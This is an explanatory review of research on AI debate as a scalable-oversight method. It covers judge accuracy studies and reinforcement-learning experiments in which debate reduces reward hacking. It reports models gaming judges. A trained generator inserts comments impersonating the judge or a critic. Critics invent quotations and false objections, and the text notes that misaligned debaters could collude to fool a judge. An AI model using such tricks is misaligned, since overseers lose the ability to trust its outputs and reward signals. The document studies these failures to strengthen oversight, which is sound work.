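Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, with rewards near zero and estimates that still varied widely. The largest version took four days to complete 120 rounds.

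A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the last one was not directly related to the one before it. The estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou do not consider this a refutation of the protocol. They blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can learn. They argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The theorem assumes a prover that can split claims sensibly and answer the parts, and these provers could do neither. They also changed so little during training that they can hardly have settled into a bad strategy. The estimator learned from verdicts on the subclaims themselves, which a real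 debate would not provide, and it still failed to give useful probabilities. With short debates, no planted errors and no measure of obfuscation, the experiment did not test the protocol on the problem it is supposed to solve.

So the result is mainly evidence against this training set-up, with models far weaker than the leading ones of 2026. But the protocol may also be part of the problem. With $\rho=4$ and three splits, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/256, while one mistaken verdict in the last round can change the reward by as much as 1. Better models would split claims more sensibly, but they would still have to learn from a small difference in a noisy reward.

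Guan and Hou suggest working in stages. Researchers would first make sure the final verdicts are reliable, then train the estimator on a fixed set of sensible subclaims until its probabilities are accurate, and only then train both models together. They would leave long arguments with hidden flaws until last.

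## Whether debate helps people and weaker models judge correctly

Most experiments on debate have tested how reliable the verdicts are, without using them to train the debaters. Researchers prompt models or pay people to argue for particular answers, then count how often a judge picks the correct one.

### The comparisons a fair test needs

The tests follow a design called sandwiching, which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues carried out in 2022. The AI system is more capable than a non-expert but less capable than an expert. The non-expert does a task with the system's help, and the researchers check the result against the expert's work. Most debate studies replace the expert with an answer key hidden from the judge.

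The judge's accuracy after a debate means little by itself, so researchers compare it with unaided judging, in which the judge answers alone, and with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) established the usual design for consultancy by having the adviser defend the wrong answer half of the time. They meant this to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

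Debate needs to be compared with both consultancy and unaided judging. Suppose a judge working alone gets 70% of questions right, and in consultancy believes the adviser half of the time and otherwise relies on their own judgment. The adviser is right only half of the time, so the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. If debate didn't help this judge at all, accuracy would stay at 70%, still ten points higher than in consultancy. Comparing debate only with unaided judging can also mislead. If the debaters know facts that the judge lacks, accuracy may rise just because someone passed on the facts, which a single honest adviser could also do.

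Some researchers therefore add open consultancy, where the adviser argues for whichever answer it picks as correct. This setup is closer to how people normally use an AI system, and harder for debate to beat.

### Stories that only the debaters could read

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran the first debate experiments on QuALITY, the reading questions that Guan and Hou later used. People argued for competing answers, with one turn each in one study and two turns each in another. Neither format made the judges significantly more accurate.

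Michael and colleagues used the same questions but hid the story from the judge. They chose science-fiction stories so nobody could answer from general knowledge. They also chose questions that readers got right with unlimited time but mostly got wrong in 45 seconds. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team, had the whole story. In each turn they could write 750 characters, up to 250 of them quoted from the story, and the software marked real quotations so the judge knew they were genuine.

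The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. If $p$ was the final probability on the true answer and $t$ the number of extra rounds, the judge scored

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

A judge who goes from 80% to 90% sure of the true answer adds 0.17 to their score, which offsets the penalty for about three more rounds. The penalty kept judges from having the debaters quote the whole story.

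Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter. Judges were nearly always close to 50–50 before reading any arguments, so both formats helped. The consultancies started about four months after the debates, so the judges had more practice by then, which should have favoured consultancy.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate and consultancy did equally well. Michael and colleagues suggested that the model might not yet be good enough at arguing or deceiving. Their review of the human sessions fits this explanation. In 46% of wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence that a more skilled debater might have found. In consultancy, 52% of errors came from advisers who kept relevant evidence from the judge, a problem that more skilled advisers would make worse.

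Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then found a clear benefit from debate between models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also hid the story from the judges and marked real quotations. To make the debaters more persuasive without training them, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and pick the one it rated most convincing.

| Hidden-story study | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
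|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, model debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model debaters and judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges came close to the 89% accuracy that people reach on such questions when they can read the story, but the model judges did not come close to the 92.5% that GPT-4-Turbo reached with the full text.

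Khan and colleagues also found that with more persuasive models, judges chose the correct answer more often in debate but less often in consultancy. In debate, the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. In consultancy, it helped advisers with the wrong answer more than those with the correct one. This matters because training pushes models to become more persuasive.

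### When the judge can see everything the debaters see

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these results depend on the hidden text. The study used nine sets of two-option questions. Three sets had a text that only the debaters could read, five had no hidden text and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one involved images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters and consultants, and four models of different strength served as the judges.

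Debate beat consultancy on every type of question. When the text was hidden from the judges, debate also beat unaided judging for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did even better when they could read the text themselves.

Debate helped much less when no text was hidden from the judge. On the mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, Gemma 7B did worse after a debate than alone, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse. Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak to use the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from debaters no stronger than itself. If they are right, the two judges of middling strength are the best guide, and for them the benefit was small or absent.

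The researchers then looked only at cases where a model had argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In open consultancy, judges agreed with the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge who always agreed would reward every mistake, yet would still score 84% on the questions without a hidden text, because the model's own choice was right that often. In debate, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Catching mistakes probably matters more for training, because the model can already produce the right answers.

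Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Asking judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict didn't help either, and sometimes made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models judge debates poorly because they are trained mostly to answer questions directly, and that some training in judging would help, but they did not test this.

### People with opinions of their own

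People often already hold views on a real dispute before they judge it. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy. Model judges told to adopt a persona with such views did better than both the human judges and models without a persona.

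Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, adapted this design to subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. Participants chose between two statements on a specific point, read a debate, and chose again. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words. One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, while the false one was that it paid for research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The debater with the true statement could point out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976.

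The study collected 507 human judgments over five experiments. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These changes are hard to compare because the debate group started ten percentage points lower and had more room to improve. The main debate group also included more people with a false general belief about the subject, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

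Two other groups help with this problem. Their members read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with others. Adding them to the main group gives 324 people who started at 48.5%, close to the consultancy group's starting figure.

| Format | People | Accuracy before and after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, main group | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
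| Debate, all three groups | 324 | 48.5% → 58.6% | 25 of 157 | 58 of 167 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

People corrected wrong answers about as often in both formats, but of those who started out right, 44% gave up their answer in consultancy, compared with 16% in debate. An adviser arguing for the wrong answer met no opposition in consultancy, and apparently talked many people out of correct answers. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while accuracy fell slightly. In the main debate group, confidence rose from 58 to 68.

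The evidence that debate improves people's judgment remains after allowing for the different starting points. The evidence that it leads to better final verdicts than consultancy is weaker, because one group had only 80 people, so the ten-point gap could be chance. An accuracy of 58.6% would also make a poor training signal, because about four verdicts in ten would reward the wrong debater.

Developers could discard the verdicts that judges were unsure of. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of verdicts reached that level of confidence, and they probably came from the easier questions, so a model trained on them would learn less about the hard questions.

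Carro and colleagues also asked a separate group about a different point after the debate. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might then be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had improved readers' general understanding of the topic, they should answer this question better too. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it on the new question, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in a group of 89.

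The researchers wrote the statements themselves from published sources and had no outside experts check them. Answering the questions also depended on knowing facts. For example, a reader who learns that Concorde flew passengers needs little reasoning to reject the false statement about airliners.

### Several judges

Individual judges' mistakes may cancel out in a group. To test this, Carro and colleagues put 216 people who had already judged debates into groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of the 72 groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to more confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest accuracy human judges reached in the study. Simple averaging would be expected to produce about this result, since three independent judges who are each right 60% of the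 time have a correct majority 65% of the time.

People who read a debate and then briefly discussed it in groups of two to four did not become more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, though their confidence rose by five points. Another group discussed the question with two language models, one arguing for each statement. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. It therefore seems better to collect independent human verdicts than to pay for discussion.

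Panels of language models gained less from voting. Some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were instructed to hold a true general belief about the subject, and others a false one. In panels of three, the majority was correct in 50.5% of cases before the debate and 53.8% after, too small a change to count as a gain. Panels of seven did not do significantly better. Forcing three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because copies in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right.

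Discussion did raise the accuracy of mixed panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Each judge on these panels had its own demographic persona and could be a different model. Carro and colleagues varied the models and personas together, so the gain could come from either. How far a varied panel can make up for mistakes that most people share is a separate theoretical question.

### Models as judges of facts they already know

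Carro and colleagues got mixed results when a single model was the judge. The models already knew most of the answers, which left little for a debate to add. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant, and three other commercial models hardly changed. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

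The researchers also instructed models to start from a false general belief, to see whether a debate would correct it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that ignored a good argument may just have been following the first instruction.

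### Critics that know more than the judge

Questions about code and logic test reasoning better, because the judge can see the whole problem and still fail to solve it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy condition had no critic, and the proposer defended its own solution.

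This format never forces a model to argue for something it thinks is false, so debate is not compared with an adviser that has to lie, which would be easy to beat. The researchers averaged how well judges recognised correct solutions and how well they recognised incorrect ones, so a judge who approved everything would score badly.

| Task | Debater and judge | Share solved alone, debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked the claims, consultancy → debate |
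|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs and made no difference in the last two. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row was only 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues treat that as the safer estimate. Adding a second consultant did not have the same effect on the code problems, so more material alone does not explain the gain.

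Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. First, the critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. A debater that is better at solving the problems, or better at checking solutions than at producing them, isn't enough, since both were true in all five pairs.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. The last column of the table shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the two pairs without a gain, judges checked much less after a critic had spoken, and mostly summarised the disagreement. A good critic might point out an input that makes a program fail, but this helps only if the judge traces what the program does with that input.

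Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the data cannot show which matters more. The models in the successful pairs were also the most capable overall. With only five pairs, the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis.

Judges in the successful pairs ended up within three points of the critic's accuracy. Someone who only wanted the best available verdict could have used the critic's verdict without a judge. The judge becomes important when the critic has an incentive to mislead, and the critic had no such incentive here.

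Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94 to 99% of the time, so rebuttals added almost nothing. This result and the earlier finding that one round worked as well as three suggest that the experiments mostly measured the value of a second opinion. In the theorems on debate, the potential benefit is much larger because each further round lets the debaters narrow a large dispute to a smaller one. None of these studies has shown that happening with language models and ordinary arguments.

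### Letting the debaters change their minds

If two honest experts disagree, making them defend fixed positions may be a poor way to find out who is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, told two models to look for the source of their disagreement and let each adopt the other's answer at any time. They tested this with small models as judges, on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions where one model had initially been right and the other wrong.

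| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Collaborative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better consultant's first answer, without a judge | 64.6% |

The rise from 19.6% to 49.2% is not good evidence that debate helps, because the judge working alone had to choose among all the options, whereas a debate narrowed them to two, one of which was always right. A judge who chose between the debaters at random would have scored 50% on average.

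Collaboration did better because the models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted it almost every time. So the 62.1% mostly measures how often the models agreed on the right answer after discussion, and it is slightly below the score from always accepting the stronger model's answer. The benefit also disappeared with GPT-4, a stronger judge.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions honestly, and say that debate and collaboration are similarly vulnerable if they don't. But collaboration seems more vulnerable. If two dishonest models agree on a convenient falsehood, the judge gets no warning, whereas a debater who wins by exposing falsehoods has a reason to point it out. Debate is meant for models that developers don't trust, while collaboration looks useful for getting better answers from models they already trust.

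### What a hidden text can stand in for

Debate has helped most when the debaters could show the judge new evidence that the judge could confirm. For the stories, this evidence was marked quotations, and for code it was inputs that made the program fail. The judge also has to be capable enough to use the evidence, which the smallest models were not, and still have something to learn from the debaters.

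Hiding a text from the judge meets these conditions almost automatically. Suppose two people have to judge which of two chess moves is better. One is a strong player who can't see the board but can work out the answer once the debaters have described where the pieces stand. The other is a beginner who can see the board. The debaters can point out a threat, but the beginner may not see whether the reply to it works, and nothing the debaters could quote would settle the question.

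The hidden-story experiments resemble the strong player's situation. They show that rival debaters can bring out the important parts of a text that the judge hasn't read. This is useful because an AI system may base its answer on thousands of documents or a large body of code that nobody has time to read. But the judge could have answered the question by reading the story, so these experiments provide little evidence about arguments that a judge couldn't follow even with access to all the material.

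The programming problems and grid puzzles come closer to the beginner's situation, and debate helped there when the critic could reduce a mistake to something small enough for the judge to check. This is evidence that debate can bridge some gaps in reasoning ability, but the tests included no obfuscated arguments, so the evidence doesn't extend to them. The size of the gap also matters. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured oversight in four games, including debate. Elasky and colleagues report that debate did best at a given difference in skill, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

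The debaters may have made the judge's job easier. Kenton and colleagues note that developers had already trained the debating models to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for false answers. A model that has learned to win debates could be much better at defending falsehoods, or at exposing them.

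## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Most of the debaters in the previous section's experiments had never been rewarded for winning. Training a model to win moves it towards whatever the judge approves, including answers the judge approves by mistake. A judge who does well on a fixed set of transcripts may therefore do badly on what the model writes after training.

### How training finds a judge's errors

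Suppose a model gets about half of its answers right. The judge gives correct answers a reward of 0.8 and ordinary wrong answers 0.2. One answer in a thousand is wrong but contains a phrase that always fools the judge, so it earns 1. The RLHF formula from the first section, where $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high reward, then gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Average reward | Correct answers | Answers with the phrase |
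|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 98% | 1.5% |
| 40 | 0.97 | 14% | 86% |

Accuracy rises at first because training removes ordinary mistakes. Then the model relies increasingly on the phrase, and accuracy collapses while the reward keeps rising. Someone who tested the judge on the untrained model's answers would see the phrase only once in a thousand answers and might reasonably ignore it.

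In a debate, a critic can point out the trick. If this brings the trick's reward below 0.8, training no longer favours it. But the critic earns a reward when the judge rejects a solution, so training also favours false objections that the judge will believe.

### Early experiments with assigned answers

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories the judge could not see. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers, though, and that seems to explain the improvement, since more skilled debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

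In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the same kind of question while keeping the judge fixed. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training consultants to persuade the same judge did not raise it.

The debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story after training as before. Their success relative to each other was also about the same with a second judge that was not used in training. For the consultants, success with one judge was a much poorer guide to success with the other, which suggests that they had learned the quirks of the judge they trained against.

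Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when it read arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's work.

Both experiments assigned each debater an answer to defend, so training could improve its arguments but not its choice of answer. Guan and Hou did not assign answers to their small models, but those models learned little from prover-estimator debate.

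### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

The most informative experiment so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model that produces its own answers. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model replaces the human judge.

1. The generator receives a mathematics problem and writes a solution.
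2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. If a fraction $r$ of the votes supports the generator, the generator earns $r$ and the critic earns $1-r$.

For example, if six of the eight votes go to the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students.

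A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, with different instructions for each. Each role gets roughly half of each training batch. Both players can reason privately before writing the text that the judge sees. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen during training. It solves 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training starts slightly below that level but soon exceeds it.

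Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the single-player method, the judge scored the generator's solution without a critique. In the other method, a program rewarded final answers that matched the known ones. The researchers used the known answers only for measurement in the debate and single-player runs.

In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they would keep only the generator's first answer after training. The critic's job is to improve the reward signal. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible regardless of its merits, so it may lie. The method succeeds if the generator learns to answer correctly, even if the debates contain false claims.

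### Rising reward and falling accuracy

To detect judge hacking, the researchers tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They used a measure called the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of each it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct scores 0.

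Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is right 87% of the time, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.69. If the generator then learns to get 24 of the wrong solutions accepted, the judge is still right 69% of the time, but its MCC falls to 0.14.

In the single-player runs, reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Accuracy on held-out problems rose briefly, then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy took longer to peak but reached a higher level and stayed there.

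| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Training on known answers shows roughly how much this model could gain from a reliable reward. With unrounded figures, debate recovered this share of the gap:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

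The 45% is a rough estimate because it comes from three single-player runs, four debate runs and only one run with known answers. If the true peak with known answers were 75.85%, the low end of Kenton and colleagues' range, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. They also estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too confident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

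Staying at the peak matters more than the extra two points, because the researchers needed the known answers to tell when the single-player model was at its best. Developers who lack such answers could easily train past that moment without realising it.

Some of debate's stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and used only half of each batch to train the generator's solutions. Both changes could delay hacking even if the critiques were useless. The higher peak and the models' behaviour suggest that slower training is not the whole explanation.

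The single-player model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not learn to impersonate the judge or a critic.

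The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge, and to quibble about the wording of problems, which rarely worked. In most runs its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because it got no reward if conceding helped the generator win all eight votes.

Kenton and colleagues looked for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had warned about. They matched versions of each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic improved for about the first quarter of training and the generator for about the first 40%. The researchers found no clear cycles after that.

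They also found that learning to please a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. When they cut the training set to a fifth, the model trained on known answers did much worse on held-out problems, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward on them. This is probably because one trick can fool the judge on many problems, whereas each problem may need its own mathematics.

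Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its performance then fell faster than in the ordinary single-player runs.

### A weaker judge and an added rebuttal

The standard judge could solve most of the problems itself, so it may not have relied much on the critiques. Kenton and colleagues therefore weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They then compared showing the judge a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and the generator's rebuttal.

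Hacking developed much faster with the weaker judge. A critique slowed it, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, training under the weaker judge nearly matched the accuracy that the standard judge achieved with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference.

This is better evidence for longer debates than the tests with untrained debaters. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals in that setting, but they did not study whether rebuttals help in training.

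The debates themselves were less encouraging. Against the weaker judge, the critic often made up quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. It wrote in bold and capital letters, and the generator answered in the same style and accused the critic of misconduct. But the judge focused more on the mathematics when the debate included a rebuttal. The rebuttal may have helped mainly by exposing the critic's false claims.

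The researchers also instructed some models to mislead the judge. At first, a generator with these instructions gave wrong answers on purpose, and sometimes revealed that it was supposed to do so. Training overrode the instructions, and peak accuracy was close to that of models with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test and leave learned misbehaviour to future work. Debate also depends on both players trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, and they assume that training starts with models that don't cooperate in this way.

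### Why the critiques had to be short

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to find long objections convincing whether or not they were sound. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward, and if the judge rejects every solution, a correct one earns no more than a wrong one.

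The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. The limits applied only to what the judge could read, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the generator's accuracy remained stable. Since 150 was the highest limit tested, the length at which critiques start to do harm is unknown.

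The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing an objection, while the generator has to write something that will survive any objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some value in this, because it pushes the generator to write very convincing solutions. But a correct solution can still lose if the judge cannot tell that an objection is false.

A word limit also restricts honest critics. In 150 words, a critic can easily point out that a solution divides by zero, but it may not have room to explain an unusual case in which a plausible argument fails. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback, and they think critics will hack the judge unless developers restrict the players.

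A separate experiment suggests that the critic could often tell whether a solution was correct but couldn't convince the judge. The researchers froze the generator and trained the critic using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that its verdicts may be too hard to change.

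The critic and the generator are the same model; separate models would double the memory needed. Developers can throw away the critic's text after training, but the experiments did not test whether a model that learns to bluff as a critic also becomes less honest in other tasks.

### Why similar experiments gave different results

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also used reinforcement learning, mathematics problems and a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy also rose during debate training in that experiment, but the judge got worse. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution, then condemned it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. These results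 come from a single random seed, so they may not be typical.

The generator's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and harsh critiques lead the judge to accept only 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right only 35% of the time, but a correct solution earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours correct solutions. Training stops working when false objections remove the difference in acceptance rates, as they probably did in Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

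Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, studied the effects of optimisation without training a model. Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then selected those that did best with the judge. They could choose separately how hard to optimise the solutions, critiques and rebuttals.

Suppose the judge gives a correct solution scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 after three different critiques, and gives a wrong solution 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3. If the critiques are picked at random, the wrong solution scores higher on average, 0.73 against 0.70. If the judge sees the most damaging critique of each solution, the correct one scores higher, 0.6 against 0.3. Training the critic to find the most damaging critique should therefore help the judge choose correctly in cases like this.

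Optimising the critic made almost no difference on average. The test used 28 questions covering programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, when the researchers selected solutions by the judge's score alone, accuracy fell as the score rose. Adding an unoptimised critic prevented this, and choosing the strongest critiques added almost no further benefit. Rebuttals helped with the programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. With so few questions, the researchers could not rule out a small benefit from optimising the critic.

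It did help on some programming problems, where a stronger critique could supply an input that made the program fail. One program had to calculate how many random moves a token needs, on average, to visit every point on a tree. For three points in a line, with the token starting in the middle, the program gives 6. The correct answer is 5, because the token takes one move to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other. One critique also calculated 6 and reported no error in this case, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. Another critique calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The winning critique was right that the program failed, but its own answer was also wrong.

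| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the critic improves | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among existing critiques |
| Length of critiques | At most 150 words | Up to several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which reasons before voting | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the initial debating model | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B, which gives a one-word verdict |
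| Difficulty of the problems | The model starts at just under two thirds correct | The model could already solve most of them | The model solves at most 60% of its attempts |
| Effect of optimising the critic | The judge stays reliable for longer | The judge rejects more correct solutions | Little or no overall effect |

The two training experiments probably turned out differently mainly because their critiques differed in length. When Google DeepMind's researchers removed their limit on length, their critic also came to dominate the game. The strength of the judge may matter too. Google DeepMind's critic bluffed more often against the weakened judge, and Wells and colleagues found that a stronger judge got worse more slowly.

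Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of their problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words) to leave room for improvement. A generator that has little mathematics left to learn may gain more from persuasion, and a critic that seldom finds a real error has more incentive to invent one. This is plausible, but nobody has varied the length limit, the judge and the problems separately to see which matters most.

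The results from Arcadia Alignment differ for another reason. Training can make a rare trick common and carry it over to new questions, as happened with the impersonated judge, whereas selection can only pick from what a model already writes and starts afresh on every question. An unoptimised critic may catch a generator's ordinary mistakes but miss the habits the generator acquires over a long training run. In line with this, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that critics that did not learn alongside the generator worked no better than no critic.

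### What mathematics with known answers leaves untested

All the judges in these training experiments were language models. A long training run needs far more verdicts than people could give. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would instead have people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something goes wrong. It is unclear how well people would spot judge hacking in these audits. Capital letters and made-up quotations are easy to notice, but a critic trained against more careful judges might learn subtler tricks.

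Mathematics is in some ways easy to judge, because every problem has a definite answer. A research plan or a policy recommendation has no answer key, and a persuasive argument for a bad one may be much harder to tell from a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by using a more powerful model's opinion as a stand-in for the truth. This would show whether training brings the generator closer to that opinion, including any mistakes in it.

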